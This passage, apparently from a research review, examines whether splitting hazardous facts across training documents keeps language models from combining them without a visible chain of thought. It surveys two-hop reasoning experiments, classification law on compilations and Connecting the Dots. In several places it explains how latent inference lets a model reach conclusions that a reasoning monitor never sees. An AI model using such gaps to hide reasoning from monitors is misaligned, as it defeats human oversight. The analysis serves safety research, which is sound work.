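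The most informative prompts form a series. The shortest begins with Belgrade. The model has to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. In longer versions, the model must first identify Belgrade from a description.

| The question begins with | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
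| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same capital, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The tester concluded that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. The tester wrote many of the prompts from scratch, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the sample of 24 prompts was small and informal, and the tester chose the series above because it was instructive.

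Long chains are also harder to interpret, because some of their facts may appear together in pretraining documents. An article about Ulm will often mention both that Einstein was born there and that the city lies on the Danube, so those two facts share many documents even if no document contains the whole chain. The facts in the last steps rarely appear together, because hardly anybody has a reason to write about the length of an inventor's surname and the periodic table in the same text. Astra's perfect score on the Belgrade version is therefore better evidence that it can combine separate facts than its 20% on the longest chain.

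Part of the jump may come from Astra's design. The tester suspects looping, in which a model passes its input through the same layers more than once, which gives it more chances to retrieve a fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more capable model. If the tester is right, a change in architecture can abruptly weaken the first premise, however the developer handled the training text.

### The trend across generations

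Ward, Gould and Woodruff made the broadest measurement of reasoning without a chain of thought in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. They estimated each model's time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon without a chain of thought was about three minutes. From 2019 to 2026, the horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

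Ward and colleagues extrapolated this trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Early indications are that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about 30 minutes, though this figure is apparently based on competition mathematics. If it holds for a wider range of tasks, Astra reached the level projected for 2030 about four years early.

These figures are about reasoning in general, and cover tasks much more varied than two-hop questions. Some of the tasks test recall, so Ward and colleagues accept that the horizon measures reasoning imperfectly. They add that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning. An earlier study found that the horizon on software tasks with a chain of thought doubled about every 182 days, or twice as fast. Up to GPT-5.5, then, the tasks that models could do only in writing were growing faster than those they could do silently. This supports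 the part of the third premise that relies on monitoring, but not the first premise, which depends on what models can do silently.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that the ability to combine facts silently appears late. *Physics of Language Models* found the first signs of it only in its largest training runs. The best models there reached about 50% on the birth-year questions, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first. The prompt supplied the facts, so the experiment tested the skill of combining them, not the effect of shared documents. Still, the result suggests that experiments on small models will tend to make the first premise look stronger than it is for large models.

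This is a reason to be cautious about the best evidence on the other side. Karmim and colleagues trained models with only 124 to 774 million parameters on facts about 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the models also saw texts that combined facts, for example by stating the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers tried nine formats for these texts. Two-hop accuracy on new questions about the people in the texts reached 76% with the best format, but accuracy for the remaining people stayed at 1–2% with every format.

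Karmim and colleagues found that accuracy was no better at 774 million parameters than at 124 million, so they expect larger models to fail in the same way on people who never appeared in a text that combined facts. The Llama experiment is hard to reconcile with a strict version of this claim, since Llama answered some questions about Nadia, who never appeared in such a text. The difference may come from the bridge entity. The friends and enemies of the people on whom the small models failed had never linked facts in a combined text, whereas a real programming language has probably done so many times.

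If that explanation is right, a model's ability to combine two facts depends on how often writers have used the bridge entity as a link, not on whether the two facts shared a document. Splitting a few documents would then do little, because the bridge entity would still serve as a link in all the others. Another of Karmim and colleagues' results also suggests that stating two facts together is not always enough for a model to combine them. In their small models, combined texts that always named the bridge entity, for instance by giving the friend's name as well as the friend's birthday, left accuracy at 2%. Texts in ordinary language that omitted the friend's name raised it to 54%. The researchers leave open whether related facts that appear together in long natural documents would have the same effect as their combined texts.

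### How much of the premise is left

Rising scores on combining facts from separate documents do not by themselves show that the first premise has weakened, because the word "mainly" makes that premise a comparison. Let s be the rate at which a model silently combines facts that shared a document, and d the rate for facts that did not. Splitting documents can lower the model's rate by at most s − d. The evidence shows that d has risen between model generations, at least for trivia, but if s has risen just as much, the difference is unchanged.

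No published study appears to measure both rates for a current model with comparable facts. Balesni and colleagues measured both, but only for invented facts in one small model. Yang and colleagues measured d but not s, and Greenblatt probably did the same.

Because s can't exceed 100%, the difference that separation makes can't exceed 100% − d. This maximum shrinks as d rises, whatever happens to s. If the facts in Greenblatt's two-hop questions really were separate, the maximum is about 90 percentage points for GPT-4 and 40 for Gemini 3 Pro with filler. On the Belgrade question, it is zero for GPT-6 Astra.

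"Mainly" was a fair description of most models in 2024, except for questions whose bridge entity was a country. For the strongest models of late 2026, it is at best unproven and probably false for well-known facts and short chains. It may still hold for rare facts, longer chains and the smaller open-weight models that people can run on their own computers. A developer also has to choose the training text before knowing how well the finished model will combine facts, so relying on separation means assuming that the next model will be worse at this than the recent trend suggests.

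## Why sharing a document helps a model combine facts

Splitting a document is a useful safeguard only if sharing the document is what lets a model combine the facts. The cause could instead be something that accompanies sharing, such as text that already uses the facts together. Researchers have offered three explanations, and each predicts a different result from separating the facts.

| Explanation | Why a shared document helps | Predicted effect of splitting it |
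|---|---|---|
| Direct association | The answer entity follows the head entity in the text, so the model learns to predict one from the other | Large, unless the link can form in another way |
| Role mismatch | The model can bypass a bridge entity that it has learned to name but cannot use for a second lookup | Large for new or obscure bridge entities, small for familiar ones |
| Practice | The document may use the second fact as a second hop | Small if other text uses that fact in the same way |

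More than one of these can be true, and several experiments bear on two of them at once.

### A direct link from head to answer

Balesni and colleagues suggest that their same-document result comes from direct association, since "Russ" is predictive of "Showing" only when the two share a document. If this is right, splitting the document prevents the model from linking them.

However, a model can also form such a link from facts it learned separately. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) on single facts about invented entities. The models could not combine these facts. They then added training examples in which the model reads the name of a bridge entity and repeats it. In the simplest version of the task, this raised accuracy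 on two-hop questions to almost 100%, although no training example mentioned both the head and the answer.

Even a single-layer model succeeded. It could not have looked up one fact and then the other, so it must have used a shortcut. According to the researchers' mathematical analysis, the shortcut arises because training tends to produce solutions that reuse the same structure for several tasks. The bridge entity has to predict both itself and the answer, and the head entity has to predict the bridge. A solution that reuses structure across these three tasks also gives the head entity a tendency towards the answer.

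The shortcut works less well when there are more possible relations. As the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell steadily in every type of model the researchers tested. Another team later tried a similar method with 20 relations that could appear in either hop, and its model answered no two-hop questions correctly.

Lin and colleagues also found signs of direct association in larger, pretrained models that they had fine-tuned on single real facts. They gave the models prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention the author. If a model had learned to answer the full two-hop question, the author's birth city had usually also become much more probable after the shortened prompt. If the model still failed the question, the probability had risen only slightly. This correlation doesn't prove that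 the association caused the models to succeed.

The researchers argue that ordinary pretraining already teaches models to repeat names, an ability their small models lacked. If so, a large pretrained model could link two facts from separate documents by association, and splitting the facts up would achieve less than the experiment with Russ and Hay suggests.

### An entity learned as an output but needed as an input

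Balesni and colleagues propose that models fail to combine facts from separate documents because the bridge entity is an output in one fact and an input in the other. When a model learns whom Russ married, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but to find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input. The internal state that makes the model write "Hay" may not be one that it can use to look up another fact. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes the name and then reads it as input.

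They had already ruled out a simpler explanation, that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. A transformer processes text through its layers in a fixed order. If the marriage is stored in the 20th layer and the birthplace in the 10th, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But random storage would put about half the pairs in the right order, so this problem alone should leave accuracy at around 50% or higher, not at chance.

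The researchers tested the idea by forcing the model to store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the marriages, then only a group of higher layers on the birthplaces, and finally all the layers on two-hop examples. They ran these stages twice. The model's loss on the two-hop questions fell slightly, but it still could not answer them without a chain of thought.

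Next, they tried to make Llama identify the bridge entity internally by adding a training penalty on the network's state just after it had read a description such as "Russ's spouse". One version penalized states from which the word "Hay" could not be predicted, and another penalized states that differed from the one that represents "Hay" as an input word. Llama learned to satisfy the penalty for the training examples but not for the bridge entities in the test questions, and accuracy did not improve. The researchers note that the penalty encouraged the model to identify the bridge entity but not to use it for a second lookup.

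*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* offers more direct evidence of a mismatch. In its experiments, fine-tuning taught models a false fact about a known entity, such as that a person had become a citizen of Japan. The models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time. But when asked for the head of state of the person's country, they answered correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with just over half for the same chains of facts before the change.

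In Qwen2.5, one of the models, the description "the country she is a citizen of" still usually produced a state closer to the old country than to the new one. The experimenters replaced this state with the state that the new country's name produced in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions then rose from 21–28% to about 55%. The model could therefore perform the second lookup once the bridge entity was in a form its middle layers could use. This may also explain why the penalties failed, since their targets were either output words or raw input words, and neither has this form.

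The models in these experiments already knew the bridge entities, so the results do not fully explain the failure with Russ and Hay, where the bridge was also invented. They do suggest that the obstacle is how a model stores a fact, regardless of which document the fact came from. Pretraining text mentions a familiar country or substance in many different roles, which probably gives the model a usable representation of it. If so, separation would protect mainly against combinations that depend on an obscure bridge entity.

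### Practice as a second hop

According to the practice explanation, a model can use a fact as the second hop only if it already used that fact as a second hop during training. The first hop during training could have been a different fact.

Suppose a model trains on the statement that the spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy" is Yoko Ono. The statement doesn't name John Lennon, the performer, so the model has to connect him with Ono internally or memorise the whole answer. If it learns to make the connection, it has learned to recall Lennon's spouse as a second hop. It may then be able to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", even if no training document mentions both "Imagine" and Ono.

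Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this by training small models from scratch on facts about abstract symbols. Each two-hop training example gave the head entity, the two relations and the answer, but not the bridge entity. The researchers removed every example that used certain facts as the second hop. The models then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, even if other examples used the same facts as the first hop. They did as well as before on the other new questions.

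The models also learned to use a fact in this role sooner when more of the training examples used it that way. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed all the single facts and trained a model only on two-hop examples, and it still learned to answer new combinations. For the separation proposal, this means removing the documents that state a fact outright may not be enough if other text reveals it through its consequences.

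### Four kinds of question

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* extends this work and examines what happens inside the network. Its artificial world has 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation. Each entity has 20 outgoing relations, for a total of 40,000 facts. The researchers set aside 5% of these, or 2,000 facts, which appeared in training only on their own. From the other 38,000, they built 273,600 two-hop training examples, about seven for every fact. The 38,000 facts are called practised here, and the 2,000 isolated.

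The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and the two-hop examples. They then tested it on four kinds of new two-hop questions, depending on whether each of the two facts was practised or isolated. They repeated the test with a looped model, in which the top four layers use the same parameters as the bottom four.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
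|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | About 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | About 0% | 84% |

The standard model first memorised its training examples. With much more training, it learned to combine practised facts in new ways, and later to use an isolated fact as the first hop and a practised one as the second. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop, even after 3.5 million training steps, although it could recall every fact individually.

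The reason seems to be where the network stores the facts. When the model answers a two-hop question, it identifies the bridge entity by about the fifth layer, and the remaining three layers have to look up the second fact. When the model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers can do the whole lookup, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, which a two-hop question requires them to do.

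The researchers checked this by blocking the upper layers from using the earlier position that held the needed entity. The model still answered most single-fact questions correctly, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero.

They found two fixes. One was to train the upper layers further on the isolated facts, supplied in the internal form that a two-hop question would produce. The other was to use a looped model, whose two halves share parameters, so a fact the lower half learns is also available in the upper half. The looped model needed no two-hop examples containing the isolated facts. On real facts in ordinary language, it scored 79% when only the second fact was isolated and 66% when both were.

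In this study, two facts did not have to appear together in training for the standard model to combine them. The model answered every new question that combined two practised facts, although no training example stated two facts side by side. The role each fact had played in training mattered more than whether the two had appeared together.

The practice explanation also fits the contrast between Nadia and Hay that Balesni and colleagues could not explain. Nadia's second hop was a real fact about a programming language, which pretraining text may well have used as a second hop before, while Hay's was a new fact that no training example had used that way. Practice might also explain why models combine facts through countries far more often than through years, since writers often refer to "the capital of her home country" but seldom to the prizewinner of somebody's birth year. Nobody appears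 to have checked this against a pretraining corpus.

### Practice without combined examples

Practice does not always require text that combines the fact with another. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) used a smaller artificial world of 200 entities and 20 relations, and a standard eight-layer model similar to GPT-2. As in the earlier studies, 5% of the facts appeared only on their own. The researchers then showed the model all the facts a second time, each with a meaningless token in front, which moved the fact to the position of the second hop in a two-hop example.

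The model eventually answered all the two-hop questions about the isolated facts, although it had never seen a combined example containing any of them. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the training data to see which mattered. The model failed on the isolated facts when they were the only facts that appeared in the new position, and it partly succeeded when only some of them appeared there. Without any two-hop examples, it could not combine any facts. The model seems to have needed practice at combining some facts, plus a common format that connected those facts to the isolated ones.

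In a larger world of 2,000 entities, accuracy on the isolated facts rose much more slowly and was still imperfect when training stopped. The method also relies on fixed positions in very short strings of symbols, which ordinary sentences lack. But the experiment weakens the case for separation in principle, because a model learned to combine facts that had never appeared in the same example as any other fact.

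### Learning each fact twice

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, of the AI research group EleutherAI, reached a similar conclusion in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) by measuring how much information models can hold. Earlier work had found that transformers can memorise about two bits per parameter. The researchers reasoned that different ways of answering two-hop questions need different amounts of memory, so a model's size limits which ones it can use.

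Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each has 17 relations to others, such as a boss or a best friend. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000).

- A model that stores each fact once needs 1,000 × 17 × 10 bits, or about 170,000.
- A model that stores one copy for first hops and another for second hops needs about 340,000 bits.
- A model that memorises the answer to every two-hop question needs 1,000 × 17 × 17 × 10 bits, or about 2.9 million.

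The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. When the models had to answer immediately, their performance best fit the possibility that they had learned each fact twice. When they could write a chain of thought, their performance came closer to what would be expected if they had learned each fact once. This makes sense because a model that writes down the bridge entity can start again from its lowest layers and use the same copy of its knowledge for the second lookup.

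The evidence from capacity is indirect. The models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, not the expected two, and a search of their internal states for the bridge entity did not support the idea of two copies. A separate test did support it. The researchers removed different components, such as a particular person or relation, from the two-hop training examples while keeping all the single facts. Models that answered immediately could handle new combinations of familiar first and second hops, but failed whenever training had not used one of the facts in the role the question required.

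This also applied to first hops, which conflicts with the 80% in the table above for isolated first-hop facts, although the studies' second-hop results agree. The studies used different data and model sizes, and it is not clear which difference explains the conflict.

If models need separate copies of a fact, that could help explain why longer chains are so hard, since each further hop would require a copy in another part of the network. In *ImplicitHop*, the same models that often combined two facts from memory completed no more than 12% of chains of four.

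### Predicting every word

Most of these small experiments differ from pretraining because they train the model to predict only the answer, not every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, compared the two methods in an artificial world where some entities never served as a bridge in a two-hop example. With either method, a standard eight-layer model, a simple looped model and a more elaborate looped model each correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about these entities.

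The failure of the simple loop seems to contradict its success in the table above. Zhang and Chen suggest that the difference comes from the number of two-hop examples. They used two to four for every fact that appeared in such examples, compared with about seven in the other study.

They then built new looped models that passed the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary input word. When trained only on answers, the best of these answered almost all the questions and kept doing so. When one of them had to predict every token, its average accuracy reached about 78% and then fell as training continued, although it could still recall both facts. Adding a loop therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can combine facts, and a model can lose this ability after gaining it.

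These results bear on the suspicion that GPT-6 Astra improved because of looping. Looping can make separately learned facts available for a second hop, but the results don't show that it will do so in ordinary pretraining.

### Two facts in one sentence

Karmim and colleagues came closest to testing the first premise because they trained models from scratch on natural language and strictly controlled which facts appeared together. They divided 100,000 invented people into two equal groups. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so no chain of facts crossed between the groups.

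All the models were trained on short biographies of everyone, which gave each person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer, workplace, friend and enemy. Each biography came in five versions with the details in a different order. For the first group only, the "exposed" people, the researchers added text that combined facts about two people. This text made up 70% of each training batch. They chose a high share to rule out too little training on such text as the cause of any failure.

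The added text came in two main forms. One named the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." The other left out the name, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The researchers also wrote both forms as structured records, with labels for the entity, relation and value. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They then tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the second group, whom the combined texts never mentioned.

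| Text added to the biographies | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Records of single facts | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Records that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Records that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Both forms, as sentences | 68% | 1% |
| Both forms, as sentences and records | 76% | 1% |

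These results are for a model with 124 million parameters. A similarly sized model built like Llama 3 showed the same pattern, scoring 58–78% for exposed people whenever the added text included the form without the bridge entity.

Some of the added texts also made the models worse at recalling single facts about the second group, which could explain part of the failure there, but not all of it. With the mixture that scored 76%, the model still answered 82% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly, yet even when it knew both facts, it never combined them.

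The most important result for separation is that sentences naming the bridge entity did not help, even though they put both facts in one sentence, as close together as possible, with the answer after the head entity, as direct association requires. A likely reason is that the model has already learned Delia Crane's birthplace from her biography, so it can predict "Ashford" from her name alone. Training then does little to make it connect Ashford with Marcus. If the sentence omits her name, the model must either infer who the friend is or memorise the answer.

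The successes are harder to interpret because the pretraining text may already have contained the answers to the test questions, even though fine-tuning had not included those questions. The sentences without the bridge entity added roughly 70 million tokens. The exposed people had 800,000 two-hop facts in total, so there were about 87 tokens per fact, enough to state each one several times. A model that had read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" could answer the question by recalling that sentence, without combining any facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that their models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method. Accuracy on three-hop questions, which the added text did not cover, stayed at 1–2%.

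The experiments with abstract symbols therefore provide better evidence for practice, because they tested combinations that had never appeared in training.

### Cause or sign

Putting two facts in the same document clearly helped Llama combine them in the experiment with Russ and Hay, but clearly didn't help the small models that read about Marcus and Delia. The text named the bridge entity in both experiments. One difference is that Llama could have answered the question about Russ by association alone, because his documents contained only one city. Marcus's own biography gave his birth city and workplace, and other sentences connected him with his enemy's cities, so associating him with Ashford would not have been enough for a model to know which question Ashford answered. Llama was also more than 60 times larger than the small models and had already learned from ordinary text.

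The evidence suggests that sharing a document can itself help a model combine facts in simple cases, but is more often a sign that the text uses one fact to reach another. An article about Lennon may well say that the singer of "Imagine" married Ono in 1969. This sentence gives a model both the answer and practice in using Lennon's marriage as a second hop. A search for documents that contain both facts would find this article but miss one about "Jealous Guy" that provides the same practice without mentioning "Imagine".

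Role mismatch and practice are compatible explanations on this view, because the mismatch is what goes wrong inside the network and practice is one way training corrects it. The experiments that inserted a readable form of the bridge entity, trained the upper layers or added a loop also corrected it, but without putting the two facts in the same document.

A developer trying to prevent a particular combination would then have to find every text that uses the second fact as a second hop, whatever the first fact is. There could be many more of these texts than documents containing both facts, and many might look harmless. If no such text exists, the model may be unable to combine the facts even if they stay in the same document. Splitting is most likely to make a difference in short texts about obscure entities, where the model has few other associations to confuse with the right one. No published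 experiment has varied co-location and practice independently in the pretraining text of a large model, so the size of this effect in a real corpus is unknown.

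## Whether separating facts removes the danger

Even if splitting documents worked perfectly, so that a model could no longer silently connect two hazardous facts from separate documents, the model would still have learned both facts. Splitting would make people safer only if the danger lay in combining the facts, and only if neither the model nor its user could easily recombine them unobserved.

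### Danger that lies in a combination

US secrecy law defines this kind of danger fairly exactly. Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that itself qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. To qualify, the association must, among other things, be one whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order is still in force, and *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the director of the US Information Security Oversight Office, cites it as the source of the current rules.

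*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) describes a dispute over such a compilation. A newspaper reporter asked the US Army for the resource ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set because it would show the Army's combat potential. In 1982, an appeals court sided with the Army.

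A hazard of combination is a harmful conclusion that follows from several facts together but not from any of them alone. For example, a restaurant booking and a birthday together reveal Ana's surprise party. A note that says "Ana's surprise party is on Friday" is a hazard in a single fact. Ana might also guess the secret because she is good at telling when her colleagues are hiding something, and rearranging texts would not remove that practical skill.

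Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much of the real danger lies in single facts and how much in their combination. The usual benchmarks can't supply one. WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, scores factual questions one at a time, so a model's total doesn't distinguish between the two. The test also leaves out much of what a person would need in practice. *Deep Ignorance* cautions that real capability may also depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

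The American rule is also easier to apply than its equivalent for training data would be. An official judges what a finished compilation reveals, while a developer separating hazardous facts has to predict which combinations would be harmful, often before anyone has put them together. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and requires them to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. A developer with a similar rule would leave most doubtful pairs together.

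### When the pieces are already public

The order covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it gives officials no power over a private person who assembles public facts. Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), executive orders govern almost all classification, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs this information. The Act doesn't explicitly require the information to belong to the government.

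In 1979, the government invoked the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about nuclear weapons that its writer, Howard Morland, had compiled from public sources. In March, Warren, a federal judge, granted an injunction (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*), one of the few in American history against the publication of a story, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia. It lasted about six months. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine printed the article in November. The encyclopedia's entry on the case, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009), nevertheless treats Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for classification decisions.

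The law recognises that combining facts can be hazardous, but this doesn't keep the facts separate. Quist, a classification officer at a government site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, thought this was a good reason not to classify most compilations. If the separate items are public, an adversary can collect them without spying. Classifying the compilation then costs money, protects nothing and makes the classification system less credible.

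Quist preferred to find the item that reveals the secret and classify it. Quist explains this "keystone" principle with a secret photograph cut into puzzle pieces. At least one key piece must stay secret, or anyone who collects the pieces can rebuild the picture. The Army seems to have reached the same conclusion in its dispute with the reporter. Immediately after first refusing the request, it changed its regulation so that the ratings of single units were Confidential too.

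This is an argument for removing a fact from training data rather than merely splitting documents. A model that never learned Ana's birthday can't recall it to explain the Friday booking, whether it reasons silently or in writing. A model that learned the birthday and the booking from separate documents still has both facts it needs. But removing the birthday also prevents the model from using it for other purposes. Separation is attractive because it is meant to keep both facts, but it is a weak safeguard for the same reason.

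Quist argues less convincingly that releasing one unclassified item does zero damage, so releasing any number of them also does zero damage. This assumes that damage adds up item by item, which isn't true when the hazard comes from combining the items. The current order also contradicts Quist's conclusion, since it explicitly allows officials to classify a compilation for what the items reveal together.

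Quist also opposed an exception for compilations that would take an adversary substantial effort to produce. Effort matters more for language models, because uplift often consists of saved effort. If a model takes seconds to connect public facts that a person would need a month to connect, it has increased what that person can do, even though the person could have made the same connections alone.

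The value of safeguarding the compilation therefore depends on what people can easily find elsewhere. In 1987, an American appeals court raised this question in a case about bulletins that listed defence research reports. It accepted that officials may classify a compilation but sent the case back to a lower court, partly to establish whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalogue at public libraries.

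### Letting the model write

The simplest way for a model to combine separated facts is to reason in writing. GPT-4o answered most of Yang and colleagues' two-hop questions when it wrote out its reasoning, but seldom could otherwise. Separating the facts does not prevent this, because the model still knows each one.

An ordinary user can get the connection between the separated facts just by asking, without skill or bad intent, because many chatbots now reason in writing by default before they answer. Splitting the documents doesn't change the answer this user gets. It only means that the model connects the facts in text that somebody could read, rather than inside the network.

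### Giving the model the text

A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* measured how much this weakens a safeguard based on training data. The models tested had trained on a corpus without documents about the proxy knowledge, so they lacked considerably more information than they would have if the facts had only been separated.

The researchers started with the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from a public collection of proxy material. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each abstract. Each question had to have a single correct answer that an expert would know without further context. It also had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models then answered the questions both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the relevant passage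 in the prompt.

In the open-book version, the filtered models and a model trained on the unfiltered corpus all did well, though the paper shows their scores only in a bar graph. Filtering had kept the models from learning the answers, but they could still find an answer in text they were given. Some other models in the test had also undergone Circuit Breaking, further training meant to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text. These often failed to answer even when given the abstract. No safeguard withstood fine-tuning combined with an open-book prompt.

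The open-book test was easy in that a single passage contained the whole answer, so models only had to read it and didn't have to combine two facts. However, the newer models in *ImplicitHop* were often good at combining facts from the prompt too. The filtered models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and had no training in following instructions. Larger models would presumably find the open-book questions even easier.

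The researchers point out that a model adds a limited amount when it finds harmful text with a search tool, because a person could use the same tool and read the same page. This is close to Quist's argument that an adversary can collect public items without help, and it is persuasive if the page states the dangerous fact outright.

The argument is less persuasive when the hazard comes from combining facts. No single page contains the conclusion, so a person with a search engine has to know which two pages belong together. Ana could look up the restaurant's bookings and her own date of birth, but only if she thought to connect them. Choosing the right items from many irrelevant ones takes judgement. Quist allowed that a compilation that depends on its compiler's expertise contains something the separate items lack, and that officials may have good reason to classify it. A model that runs its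 own searches and picks out the relevant pages could supply that expertise to somebody who has none.

If users already know which facts to combine and paste them into the prompt, the model adds little, and no arrangement of its training data would have made much difference. If they don't know, the model's contribution could be large and would depend on its general knowledge and skill at searching. The open-book test doesn't measure how well a model chooses pages or combines facts from several of them. Splitting documents would weaken a model's ability to search only if that ability depended on the same facts appearing together in training.

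### Facts that no document states

A provider can read written reasoning and pasted text. *Connecting the Dots* examines a way of recovering knowledge that leaves much less to read. It considers a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves indirect evidence scattered across other documents. The experiments tested whether a model could infer the fact from that evidence during training and then use it.

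The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and, for most tasks, GPT-4 on documents that each gave a small piece of evidence about something hidden. In the unnamed-city task, the cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each labelled with a code such as "City 50337". The documents gave distances and directions to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from a nearby city. The researchers added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. No training document contained a question about which city a label stood for.

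| Task | Training documents | Hidden information | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from an unnamed city to known ones | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Results of coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but some sensitivity to the bias |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of functions with random names | The formula | Defined most of the simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
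| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | Which two of five functions they are | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct values a probability of 80% on average |

The models also used what they had inferred. When asked which of several foods was common in the unnamed city, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%, even when the other choices came from neighbouring countries. This is a form of two-hop question, because the model has to connect the label to a country, a fact no document had stated, and then the country to a dish.

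The coin task shows how thinly the evidence can be spread. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models seldom stated the right bias, but the researchers could identify the training coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4 by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to a bias of 0.8.

The models seem to have made this inference during training, not while answering. The researchers put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions without allowing a chain of thought. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed the cities, coins and parity tasks. If GPT-3.5 could not work out the answers from documents in its prompt, the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have worked them out from memory while answering.

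This is a problem for a safeguard that relies on monitoring, because the inference that the developer would want to catch happens in the model's parameters during training, weeks or months before anyone asks a question. Once training has finished, the model knows "City 50337 is Paris" as it knows any other fact. It can state the fact or build on it without any written reasoning, so a monitor would see a normal answer to a normal question.

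However, the experiments used a great deal of evidence. Each city had about 5,000 training examples, and the parity task used up to 32,000 for a single question. The researchers did not test how few would have been enough. A dangerous connection hinted at in only a few scattered sentences would presumably be much harder to infer, but pretraining corpora are also far larger than these datasets and may contain more hints than anyone has noticed.

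The models also had difficulty combining several inferred facts. In the functions task, the researchers gave the models examples of how to add, subtract or chain eight of the functions, then tested them on the others. The models beat the baseline by 20% on addition and subtraction and by 6% on chaining, which the researchers call a weak ability. Chaining, where the gain was smallest, is the paper's closest test to a two-hop question in which the model has to infer both facts.

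The researchers doubted that the models of 2024 could do anything comparable in a dangerous field, where the inference would have to be much more complex. They had also built narrow datasets to bring out the effect. Pretraining data is full of irrelevant documents, which could make inference harder, but its variety could also help. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers compared, and its average error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, against about 280 for GPT-3.5. The two models may have differed in more than size, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend. Still, both are now several generations old, so it is hard to infer from their failures what a current model would miss.

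*Connecting the Dots* hid the fact and left only its traces in the training data, whereas a developer who splits documents leaves both facts in plain words and removes only the text that connects them. A model trained on the split documents therefore has less to infer. Other documents may contain traces of the connection, and the paper's results give some reason to expect that a capable model would infer the connection from them.

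### Safe data and unsafe behaviour

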